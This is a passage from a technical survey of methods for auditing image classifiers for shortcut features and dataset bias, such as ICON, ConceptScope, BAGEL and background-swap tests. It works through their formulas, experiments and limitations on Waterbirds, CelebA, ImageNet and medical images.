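*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) presents ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), a method that scores all the concepts together. It is designed for the layers of any trained network, so it needs no bottleneck. The auditor supplies held-out images with concept labels and the outcome (the true class or whatever else the network predicts). *H* holds the layer's features, with one row per image, and *C* holds the concept labels, with the outcome as an extra column. The auditor standardises every column first.

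The first step finds joint components by partial least squares, a method for relating two large tables whose columns overlap. It looks for a weighted mix of features and a weighted mix of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

$$\max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\ Cv), \qquad \lVert u\rVert = \lVert v\rVert = 1$$

On Waterbirds, the first mix might be mostly water, with some boat and some of the class label. The method subtracts what this pair of mixes accounts for from both tables, then searches for another pair. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

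Next, ICON calculates how much of the layer's variance each component explains. Let $h_i = Hu_i$ be the feature side of component *i*, $R_i^2$ the share of its variance that the concepts and outcome explain, and $\gamma_i$ a list of how strongly each feature follows it. Then

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \frac{\lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i)\,R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

ICON then divides this amount among overlapping concepts. It ranks the concepts and the outcome by the size of their weights in the component and adds them to a regression in that order. Each receives only the variance it explains beyond those already added. Suppose a component correlates 0.8 with water and 0.6 with boat, and water and boat correlate 0.6 with each other. Water goes first and receives 0.64 of the component's variance, which leaves 0.02 for boat. In the opposite order, boat would receive 0.36 and water 0.30.

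Adding up a concept's shares over all components gives its importance in the layer. The remainder, $\sigma^2$, is the share that neither the concepts nor the outcome explains:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Because the shares sum to one in every layer, the auditor can compare a concept's share across layers. A concept whose share stays large up to the prediction is a better candidate for a shortcut than one whose share shrinks before the output, which the model probably encoded but did not use.

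### Tests of ICON

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on synthetic images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance by changing one concept at a time. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, though many correlated with concepts that did. They measured error as the share of total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts. Across 90 networks, ICON's median error at the last internal layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods.

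Partial R², the closest competitor, also considers all concepts together, but it scores each concept only by the variance that no other concept can explain. At the output, where there is a single number to explain, its error was slightly lower than ICON's (0.14 against 0.15), so an auditor interested only in one class score could use ordinary regression. ICON does better in wide internal layers and with small audit sets. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the last internal layer.

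The comparison with probes is less fair because the right answer in this test is a share of variance, which ICON estimates directly and a probe does not, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of correlation is more informative. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with a probe and at most 1.2 with ICON.

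They then trained ten skin-lesion classifiers after adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. They audited all ten on the same test images, with the lens on 10% of the melanomas. The lens's importance at the output rose from about 0 to 43% across the classifiers as they relied on it more. The 43% is a share of the variance that the concepts and outcome explained together, not of the total variance.

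The clean classifier was trained on images without the lens, so any importance assigned to the lens would be a false positive. Rane and colleagues audited it on nine sets with correlations between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% importance on all nine sets, while a linear probe assigned it up to 12%. Early layers encoded the lens in both clean and affected classifiers. The clean classifier filtered it out by the last few layers, but a classifier trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas carried it through to the output.

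For brain scans, the researchers didn't know which concepts the network actually used, so they checked ICON's findings in other ways. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained it on people among whom sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

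For a network that estimates age, a probe ranked employment status second, after age, and sex third. ICON gave every concept other than age less than 1%. Rane and colleagues resampled the test set to break the link between age and each of six suspected concepts, including sex. None of these changes raised the error significantly. The researchers could not build such a set for employment status because some age groups contained no retired people.

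### What the allocation rule assumes

Giving shared variance to the strongest concept is a convention that Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false positives in screening. They acknowledge that the data cannot determine which concept should receive it. The choice matters most when two concepts are nearly tied. Suppose a component has a correlation of 0.71 with water and 0.70 with boat, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Water then receives 0.50 of the component's variance and boat receives 0.02. Another sample of photographs could reverse the order, and the auditor would report boat instead. It is safer to calculate the shares in both orders and, if they disagree this much, report the two concepts as a group.

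The rule can also hide a real shortcut, because variance shared by the outcome and a concept can be credited to the outcome. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.6 × bird + 0.4 × water, with both terms standardised and the class label used as a proxy for the bird. If the classes are equally common and 95% of the birds in each class appear on their usual background, the label and water have a correlation of 0.9. The label ranks first and is credited with 97% of the score's variance, which leaves 3% for water. On an audit set where half of each class is on water, water's share for the same classifier is 31%.

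The skin lesion and brain scan audits in which ICON found a shortcut did not test this danger, because the shortcut's correlation with the outcome was only 0.30 and 0.23, respectively. An auditor should use a set in which the suspected concept and the class are as nearly unrelated as possible. The Waterbirds test set already has this balance. With an ordinary dataset, the auditor may have to drop many typical images to achieve it.

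A concept can also decide some predictions while explaining little of the score's variance. A watermark on 1% of images that raises the score by two standard deviations explains only about 4% of the variance, even if it decides the class of every image that carries it. Rane and colleagues name a concept in their charts only if its share of variance reaches 5% in some layer. Rare concepts suspected of influencing the model need a separate test on a set of images where they are common.

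ICON assumes that a layer encodes concepts linearly. If a classifier responds to water only when the bird is dark, part of that dependence will end up in the unexplained share, where the method can't separate it from the effects of concepts missing from the list. In the skin-lesion networks, the unexplained share was about 0.8 or more in every hidden layer, so the concepts and outcome described only a small part of what those layers contained. At the output, it fell to about 0.55 for the clean network and 0.42 for the one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas.

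Rane and colleagues did not test ICON on a bottleneck, but most of the method still applies. An auditor can treat the concept activations as the layer *H* and human labels as the concepts. Applied to the single activation "webbed feet", the calculation shows how much of its variance is explained by visible feet and how much by water or the species. ICON is less necessary for the step from activations to predicted label, because a linear label predictor's weights already specify how it uses each activation. The auditor can also use a bottleneck's activations in place of human labels to study the original network, but every error in the activations' names then becomes an error in the analysis.

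### Ranking concepts by what would correct the errors

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (May 2026) uses the classifier's gradients, so its ranking depends less directly on which concepts occur together. The method, which the first section introduced, gets its candidate concepts by cutting patches from the images that the classifier assigns to one class and factorising their features into a few non-negative parts. For each misclassified image with features *a*, it moves the features in the direction that most reduces the error *L*:

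$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where *d* sets the size of the step. It then records which concepts switched on or off. For each class, a concept's score is the average of two rates: how often the step adds it to missed members of the class, and how often the step removes it from images wrongly assigned to the class. Both rates are net of changes in the opposite direction. If correcting the errors adds "water" to 70% of missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of false ones, the score is 0.65.

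On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 responded mainly to background, which filled more than 80% of their most activating patches on average. The researchers removed these concepts from the classifier's features to test whether it used them. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

On CelebA the worst group improved from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal averaged 45.4% but varied by about 18 points between runs, so the comparison is weaker. The concepts found there hardly tracked the gender label. They included hair shape, lips and eye make-up, perhaps because no single patch contains everything a classifier can use to infer gender.

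The researchers used coloured handwritten digits to test the effect of the audit set. Each digit had its own colour in 95% of the training images. One audit set kept those pairings, another made all pairings equally common, and a third gave each digit a different usual colour. The table gives averages over ten runs. Before any removal, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 31.2%.

| Audit set | Concepts above 0.55 | Correlation with colour, found / other concepts | Worst group after removing found concepts | Worst group after random removal |
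|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased as in training | 4.9 | 0.42 / 0.26 | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Unbiased | 5.7 | 0.40 / 0.16 | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Shifted | 2.7 | 0.48 / 0.14 | 30.4% | 19.1% |

The method found colour with all three sets, but the concepts it found stood out least from the rest in the biased set. A set with the same bias as the training data contains few of the errors that the method needs, such as a digit that the classifier gets wrong because its usual colour is absent. The colour must also appear somewhere in the set, or the method will have no patches to extract it from.

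In the digit experiments, removing the concepts that were found never improved results for the worst-performing group. The researchers suggest that colour and shape shared the same directions in the feature space, so removing one damaged the other. A model may therefore rely on a concept even when removing it doesn't improve those results.

The threshold of 0.55 produces some false positives. In classifiers trained on unbiased digits, no concept scored above 0.7, but one or two per run passed 0.55, and these had almost no correlation with colour. An auditor should run the method on a classifier known to be unbiased, if one is available, before choosing a threshold. If a classifier makes very few errors, the auditor needs to find harder test images before running the method.

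### Grouping images by where a shortcut appears

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (August 2026) control for co-occurrence in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* by training two models in addition to the audited classifier. They train both on data in which the suspected property, such as the background, is nearly unrelated to the class. One is a reference classifier for the same task as the audited classifier, and the other predicts the suspected property.

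For each image, they make a heat map from each model, divide it into a grid and rank the cells. Let *u*, *v* and *w* be the ranks for the audited, property and reference models. A regression removes from *u* and *v* whatever *w* explains, and the correlation of what remains is the shortcut score:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u\mid w},\ r_{v\mid w})$$

The score is high when the audited classifier and the property model emphasise the same places and the reference classifier's emphasis doesn't explain the overlap. Swapping *v* and *w* gives a task score. Each grid cell contributes a known amount to each score, so each score can be shown as a map. Achara and colleagues sort the images into eight groups with similar pairs of maps, because a shortcut may appear in different places in different photographs.

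They applied this to CelebA, Waterbirds, ISIC, chest X-rays and tissue slides, using two network designs for each. In one CelebA group, the ten most typical images had an error rate of 90%, and nine of the ten showed men. When they used the groups to rank held-out images by risk, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether the maps show what the classifier uses. On Waterbirds, with a vision transformer, masking the strongest task regions cut accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for random regions. This supports the task maps. Masking the strongest shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.1 points but did not narrow the 41.6-point gap between the best and worst groups. The masks covered only an eighth of each picture, so plenty of background usually remained.

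Changing the features inside the network worked better. Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions narrowed the gap by 9.7 points. The control, which weakened randomly shuffled regions, widened the gap by 7.1 points. But the control didn't strengthen any regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right ones.

The approach suits an auditor who already suspects a particular property and has labels for it. The balanced Waterbirds training set alone had 10,000 images. Positive regions can also be places that two models both ignore more than expected. Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes a prediction.

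### Editing the image and comparing groups

The most direct test of reliance is to change the concept in the image and see whether the prediction changes. But an edit changes other things too. For example, pasting a bird onto a new background leaves an edge around it, and the classifier may respond to the edge.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) therefore defines reliance as a difference between two error rates:

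$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control edit})$$

One test for vision-language models erases an object from a picture but leaves the things that usually accompany it, then measures how often a model still reports the object. For the control, the model gets the same edited picture with a question about an unrelated absent object. Similarly, *HullProbe* (2026) swaps parts between photographs of different types of ship, and it measures the effect of the pasting itself by swapping parts between ships of the same type.

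The control should involve the same kind of edit as the test. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) first compared suspected shortcuts with harmless changes such as flips, crops and small colour shifts. With this control, the test also flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebos of this kind as the control instead, the test flagged none of them. For Waterbirds, the right comparison for replacing a lake with a forest is replacing it with another lake.

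Auditors also need to check that the edit worked. Alavi used a generative model to replace backgrounds and other cues. The edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check actually changed the background type. If most edits fail, the average effect shrinks accordingly, and a classifier that depends on backgrounds can appear not to. Where human-made masks exist, as they do for CUB, auditors can avoid this problem by cutting out the object and pasting it onto a real photograph.

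Swapping backgrounds shows how much a classifier's reliance on background can vary between classes. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. As a control, Li pasted each object back onto its original background and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

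Half of the classifiers were used to find the hardest way of matching objects to backgrounds. On new photographs, the 14 classifiers from the other half that passed the control averaged 43.7% accuracy on that matching and 50.3% on random ones. Most of the difference came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the classifiers used for the search, putting a building behind an aeroplane cut accuracy by 51 points compared with plain grey, while clouds cut it by 4. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

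*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found a similar spread for CLIP on 33 ImageNet classes. Varying the background lowered accuracy by an average of 23.8 points, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. These losses were measured against the original photographs, so the editing itself may account for part of them. In both sets of results, an average over all classes would have hidden the worst cases, so an audit should report the effect of background swaps for each class.

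Counting changed predictions is a poor way to detect shortcuts when a classifier has several, because changing one can leave the others to produce the same prediction. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, such as a coloured border. Changing one cue at a time and counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five training runs. Measuring how much the score changed revealed all eight.

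Accuracy by group has the same weakness if the auditor checks each property separately. Alavi also made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified 97.3% of test images when only the watermark conflicted with the bird's class, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. Auditors should therefore test suspected shortcuts in combination, at least the few that matter most.

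Sorting real photographs into groups avoids editing artefacts, but the groups may differ in more than the suspected concept. For example, birds photographed at sea may be smaller in the frame than birds photographed in a forest. A gap in accuracy between such groups is a reason to edit the concept in some of the images while keeping the bird's size and position fixed.

The same edited pictures can test the bottleneck and the original classifier together. For each bird, the auditor records both models' scores and all the concept activations on the original background, another background of the same type and one of the opposite type. If the original classifier's score changes much more with the opposite type than with the same type, that classifier relies on the background. If the bottleneck's score changes but the original classifier's does not, the bottleneck uses a shortcut that the original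 doesn't. If the "webbed feet" activation changes when only the background has changed, it fails the same kind of grounding test as the body-part blurring described earlier.

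## Tracing a finding back to the training data

When image edits show that a bird classifier relies on water, the auditor can look for the cause in the training photographs, such as water appearing more often with some species than with others. The size of this imbalance and a list of the images that contribute to it will help the owner decide what to fix.

The auditor turns the suspect concept into a query. They run the concept extractor over every training image, choose an activation above which the concept counts as present, and count the images in each class. For concept *c* and class *y*, the share is

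$$P(c \mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y}$$

where $N_{y,c}$ is the number of images of class *y* that show the concept and $N_y$ is the number of images in the class. The figures that Sagawa and colleagues give for the Waterbirds training set imply roughly these counts:

| Class | On water | On land | Share on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,060 | 56 | 95% |
| Landbird | 180 | 3,500 | 5% |

In the Waterbirds training set, the share of images with a water background is 90 percentage points higher for waterbirds than for landbirds. In the balanced test set, the two shares are equal. A concept whose share differs between classes in one dataset but not in another is probably dataset-specific. If the share differs in both datasets, the concept may be a real feature of the classes, or the datasets may share a bias because they were collected in the same way.

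The auditor should also calculate the reverse share, the proportion of images with the concept that belong to the class. About 85% of the training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, while about 98% of those with land backgrounds show landbirds, because landbirds are more than three times as common. Land is therefore stronger evidence for a landbird than water is for a waterbird. An auditor who queried only "water" by class could miss this difference.

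### When the concept extractor makes mistakes

Errors in the concept activations distort these shares. If the extractor detects water in a fraction *t* of the images that have it and in a fraction *f* of those that don't, the measured share *q* and the true share *p* are related by

$$q = tp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

With *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.05, the query would report water behind 86% of waterbirds and 9% of landbirds. The auditor can correct these figures using error rates from a small hand-labelled sample, but needs separate rates for each class because CLIP scores in particular tend to follow the class, as the tests on object parts showed.

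Errors affect lists of rare combinations most. With the same error rates, a list of waterbirds without water would have about 160 images, and roughly 106 of them would actually show water, even though the overall shares would still look reasonable. A person can look through 160 images in a few minutes, so the auditor should check the whole list by hand.

Combinations of several concepts soon become too numerous to count. For the seven misleading properties in ISIC, it is more practical to start with the 21 pairs and look for those that occur in only one class.

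### Finding faulty images

A concept can also predict a class because of faults in individual images, such as wrong labels, repeated photographs or added marks. The following procedure checks for all of these.

1. **Sort each class by the concept's activation.** Open the 50 images with the highest activations, the 50 with the lowest and 50 chosen at random. The extremes are good places to find faults, but only the random images give a fair estimate of how common faults are.

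2. **Check the labels with the background covered.** A waterbird in a forest looks like a labelling mistake to someone who expects water, yet it may be one of the 56 images that could teach the classifier to ignore the background. The reviewer should judge the bird alone.

3. **Look for copies.** Near-identical backbone features suggest that two files show the same photograph or neighbouring frames of a video. Count each group of copies once, then recalculate the shares. Suppose 60 of 200 images show a pier, but 45 of those are frames from one video. Counting the video once lowers the share from 30% to 10%. Copies that appear in both the training and test sets also make test accuracy look too high.

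4. **Look for marks.** Crop each image to the region where the concept is active, because a reviewer can easily miss a small watermark in a full photograph. If the files record a camera, hospital or website, repeat the query for each source. A tag that appears only on one hospital's X-rays may predict a disease because that hospital treats more of its patients.

5. **Test the search itself.** In a copy of the dataset, change the labels of 20 images, duplicate another 20 and stamp a mark on 20 more. The share of these that reviewers find is a rough estimate of how many real faults they would catch.

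The last step is worth the effort because the method in the next part, which could supply the rankings for this search, has not been tested this way.

### ConceptScope: finding the suspects in the dataset

The queries above start from a suspected concept. ConceptScope, which Choi and Lim published in October 2025, can search a labelled dataset without one. Choi and Lim trained its sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features for the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images. They kept 3,103 of its 32,768 units, discarding those that never responded strongly and those that responded to too many images. GPT-4o named the units from their most activating images at a cost of about $7, but the analysis doesn't use the names.

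For each class, the method first separates target concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, from context concepts. It takes up to 128 images of the class and makes two edited versions of each, one with the concept's region masked out and one with everything else masked out. CLIP then scores how well each version matches the class name. Writing $P(y \mid x)$ for that score, $x_{-c}$ for the image without the concept and $x_c$ for the concept alone, the alignment score is

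$$A(c,y) = \frac{1}{2}\left( E\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{-c})}\right] + E\left[\frac{P(y \mid x_c)}{P(y \mid x)}\right] \right)$$

In one photograph of a freight car, the original score was 0.25. Masking the train lowered it to 0.20, and keeping only the train raised it to 0.27. These scores give ratios of 1.25 (0.25/0.20) and 1.08 (0.27/0.25), which average about 1.17. Masking the railway tracks hardly changed the score, and keeping only the tracks lowered it, so the tracks are context.

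A concept counts as a target if its alignment score is at least α standard deviations above the class mean. Choi and Lim compared values of α by how cleanly each value split the concepts into two groups. The best value on average over six datasets was 0, although 1 was slightly better on ImageNet.

The method then applies a second threshold to the context concepts, based on each concept's strength, which is its average activation over the images of the class. It labels a context concept as a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of that class's context concepts.

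This rule compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. If every class in a dataset were photographed outdoors, "sky" could count as a bias concept for all of them, though it would not help a classifier tell them apart. The threshold is also relative, so it will usually flag something even in a well-balanced dataset. An auditor should treat the flagged concepts as candidates and compare each one's share across classes.

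### How well ConceptScope works

Choi and Lim tested the activations on six datasets with human labels. For each labelled attribute, they used the training labels to find the best-matching unit and its best threshold. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. In the comparison method, a language model judges whether a caption from LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, implies the attribute.

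| Dataset | ConceptScope | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| CelebA (facial attributes) | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| RAF-DB (emotions) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Stanford40 (actions) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The comparison gives ConceptScope an advantage, because the captions weren't tuned on labelled examples. The results show that a suitable unit usually exists for objects and backgrounds, and less often for textures and emotions, but an auditor without labels might not find it.

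A more direct test used datasets with known biases. Choi and Lim took the bias concepts of each class, retrieved the ten test images that activated each concept most, and measured the share that showed the planted attribute. ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as did two earlier methods. NICO++ is harder because it has six classes, each tied to its own setting, such as mammals with rocks. ConceptScope scored 73% to 74% on it, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method, which has to train a biased classifier first.

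CLIP's own biases could affect how concepts are divided into target and context. To check, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched the ocean pictures to "albatross" more strongly, at 0.281 against 0.252. The alignment score still classed the ocean as context in both sets, at 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for "seabird". This was a small test, with only one species, but three versions of CLIP trained on different data also divided the concepts of three larger datasets in nearly the same way.

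In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater. The method also linked "bridegroom" to East Asian cultural settings, mannequins to necklaces, and balance beams to gymnastics competitions. Across the real-world datasets, it found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class.

Choi and Lim then used the concepts to divide test images into four groups, by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the class's training average. They ran 34 ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs and sketches. Accuracy was generally highest when both concepts were strong, followed by only the target, only the bias concept, and neither. A weak target concept therefore lowered accuracy more than a weak bias concept did. Models that did well when both concepts were strong also tended to do well when both were weak.

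Reliance on the bias concept would produce the drop between the first two groups, but, as with any grouping of real photographs, the auditor needs edited images to confirm that the model relies on the concept.

ConceptScope describes a dataset and does not by itself show which concepts a classifier uses. Even its division of concepts into target and context reflects what CLIP needs to recognise a class. An auditor could replace CLIP's score with the audited classifier's probability for the class. Masking a concept's region would then test that classifier directly, provided the auditor also masks unrelated regions of the same size as a control.

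### BAGEL: setting the data beside the model

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, introduced BAGEL, a tool that compares concept frequencies in a dataset with concept associations inside a network. The dataset side is the share $P(c \mid y)$, using human labels where they exist and CLIP's judgements elsewhere. For the model side, BAGEL trains a probe for each concept at each layer and averages its predicted probabilities over the images of a class:

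$$P_\ell(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{x \in y} p_{\ell,c}(x)$$

Here $p_{\ell,c}(x)$ is the probability that concept *c* is present in image *x*, according to the probe on layer $\ell$. BAGEL draws classes and concepts as points and connects them with coloured lines. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the colours mean the following:

| Line | Share in the dataset | Share according to the layer | Intended reading |
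|---|---|---|---|
| Green | High | High | The model absorbed the bias |
| Blue | High | Low | The model did not learn the bias |
| Red | Low | High | The model added or amplified an association |
| Grey | Low | Low | Weak association |

In a ResNet50 trained to tell red foxes from kit foxes, most lines at the third residual layer were green. The line for "grassland" was blue, and the lines for "forest" and "brown" were red. In a DenseNet121 trained on huskies and wolves, the lines for "forest", "mountain" and "wood" were red. Chorna and colleagues interpret this as possible overfitting to the animals' surroundings.

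The red lines can be misleading because the probes give equal total weight to images with and without a concept. Suppose forest appears behind 30% of wolves and 10% of huskies, in classes of equal size, and a layer encodes the species but nothing about forests. An ordinary probe would assign wolves a forest probability of 0.30, matching the dataset. BAGEL's weighting would raise that probability to about 0.63, turning the line between "wolf" and "forest" red.

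Green lines have a similar weakness, since a layer that separates the classes can reproduce the concepts typical of each class. The auditor should check whether the probe can distinguish wolves in forests from wolves elsewhere. If it can't, the line reflects the species and not the background. If it can, the layer encodes forests, but the classifier may still not use them, a limit that Chorna and colleagues acknowledge.

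Their main evaluation doesn't settle the matter either, because a method could score perfectly using the dataset alone. They measured how many of the five most class-biased concepts in the dataset each method recovered from the network. Using the best layer of each of eight networks, one version of BAGEL recovered an average of 88% for huskies and wolves, compared with 60% for TCAV. For cats and dogs, TCAV did better, with 90% against 80%.

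An auditor can test more simply whether a model absorbed a bias by looking at its predictions. The auditor takes a test set in which the concept is equally common in every class, then measures how often it appears among the images the model assigns to each class. For example, suppose Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds bottleneck were tested on 100 images of each combination of bird type and background. Based on its accuracies, it would label 122 birds on water and 59 on land as waterbirds. Water would appear behind 67% of the predicted waterbirds but only 50% of the real ones. Because the test set is balanced, the extra 17 points come from the classifier.

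To find out whether a model amplifies a bias, the auditor repeats the comparison on new images that have the same imbalance as the training set. If 95% of the actual waterbirds are on water but 98% of the birds the model classifies as waterbirds are, the model has made the association stronger than it was in the data.

### Telling which dataset an image came from

Comparing concept shares across datasets raises the question of how much the datasets differ. In 2011 Torralba and Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier must identify the dataset an image came from. Liu and He repeated it with far larger datasets in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). Their main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). They trained on a million images from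 each and tested on 10,000 others.

The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% across all 20 combinations of three datasets from a pool of six, and was 69.2% with all six. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the main test. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

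As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three "datasets". A network could memorise small training sets but did no better than guessing on new images. The success on real datasets therefore comes from patterns that carry over to new images. They also altered the training and test images to remove technical traces such as those left by compression. Accuracy was 75.1% with heavy noise, 78.1% with heavy blur and 68.4% with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces, but could not say what the patterns were.

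*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) looked for those patterns by giving networks only one kind of information at a time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object and scene types | 69.8% |
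| Long written description | 66.1% |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

These accuracies can't be added up because the information they measure overlaps. A map of object types, for example, also contains outlines. The row for written descriptions is the most useful for a concept audit. Using only these descriptions and no pixels, a text classifier identified the dataset twice as often as chance, so much of the difference between the datasets must be something people can put into words.

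Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and more kinds of object per image, while DataComp has more products, digital graphics and plain backgrounds. They suggest that DataComp's filtering contributed, because it favoured images resembling ImageNet's, which tend to show one central object. A model can learn differences like these as shortcuts when its training data combines sources. If most of the landbirds in a new dataset came from DataComp and most of the waterbirds from YFCC, a plain background would predict the label "landbird".

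### How much of the difference is resolution

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that such classifiers exploit the original size of the images. Resizing images to the same dimensions leaves slight traces that depend on each image's original size. They generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave 1,000 of them to three trained networks. The networks assigned 75% to 83% to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

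When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all the images to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of this drop may come from losing real detail. Liu and He got 78.4% with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, although they trained on 100 times as many images per dataset. Resolution is clearly one of the cues, but probably not the only important one.

Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and claim that the datasets differ little in content. They grouped images by their DINOv2 features without using dataset labels, then matched the three groups to the three datasets as well as possible. Only 47.0% of the images fell into the group matched to their dataset. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because clustering finds the largest differences among images, such as people versus landscapes, and every dataset may contain both. Datasets can still differ reliably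 in how often each appears, or in a smaller feature such as a white background. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 66.1% accuracy from written descriptions.

### Using a concept bottleneck for the same task

A concept bottleneck would suit dataset classification because the classes are defined only by where their images came from. Every well-grounded concept that helps predict whether an image came from YFCC, for example, describes how YFCC differs from the other datasets. In a bird classifier, someone also has to judge whether each concept belongs to the class.

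No published study appears to have fitted a concept bottleneck model to this task. In the closest test, Zeng and colleagues used an existing recognition model to record which ImageNet objects each image contained. A linear model then predicted the dataset from those yes-or-no labels with 52.0% accuracy, compared with 82.0% from full images. Object names leave out style, lighting and plain backgrounds, so a broader vocabulary might close part of the gap.

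An auditor could apply the idea to a single class, for example by training a bottleneck to tell which of two datasets a waterbird image came from. The concepts that contribute most to this prediction may be dataset-specific. Those that also contribute strongly to the original bird classifier are worth testing first, because the classifier may fail when they become rarer or more common.

Resolution is a serious problem for this design. Saleknia and Sabokrou used an image-enhancing model to make sharper copies of DataComp images with the same content. A linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features distinguished the copies from the originals with 76.6% accuracy. In a post-hoc bottleneck on those features, the scores for concepts such as "beach" or "logo" could therefore reflect image quality.

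The auditor can reduce this risk by bringing all images to a similar quality, using few concepts and passing only yes-or-no activations to the label predictor. The auditor can also compare images with enhanced copies, since a concept's activation should stay nearly the same when only the sharpness changes. Another check is to split one dataset at random and test whether the bottleneck can tell which half new images came from. It should do no better than guessing.

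Comparing two datasets will not reveal a bias that both share. If two teams photographed nearly all their waterbirds on lakes, "lake" would not help to tell the datasets apart, however much the bird classifier relied on it. The auditor therefore still needs to compare how often the concept appears in each class within each dataset.

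## Correcting the data or the model and testing the result

If a bird classifier makes mistakes because it relies on water, removing that reliance should reduce them. A correction therefore tests the audit's finding as well as repairing the model. Accuracy should improve for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so worst-group accuracy is a better measure than average accuracy. Accuracy may fall slightly on the usual combinations, where water does help. Auditors should write down these predictions before the correction, because afterwards almost any change can seem to support the finding.

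### Deleting a concept's weight

The simplest correction is pruning, which permanently sets a concept's weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it in 2022 on ten small MetaShift tasks with five classes each. In each task, every training image of one class contained a second object that was absent from that class's test images. For example, one model was trained on tables with dogs and tested on tables with cats. Pruning set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. A second version also scaled up the remaining positive weights for "table" until the total positive weight was the same as before pruning. The table gives average accuracy on the affected class.

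| Correction | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid with a second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Pruning | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Pruning and rescaling | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning on images from the test setting | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Fine-tuning shows roughly what an owner could gain by collecting the right photographs. Pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of that gain without any new images. It helped the hybrid less, probably because the second predictor can still detect the dog. Pruning raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, as high as with fine-tuning, for cars photographed with cats in training and dogs in testing, but accuracy stayed at 76% for beds photographed with dogs in training.

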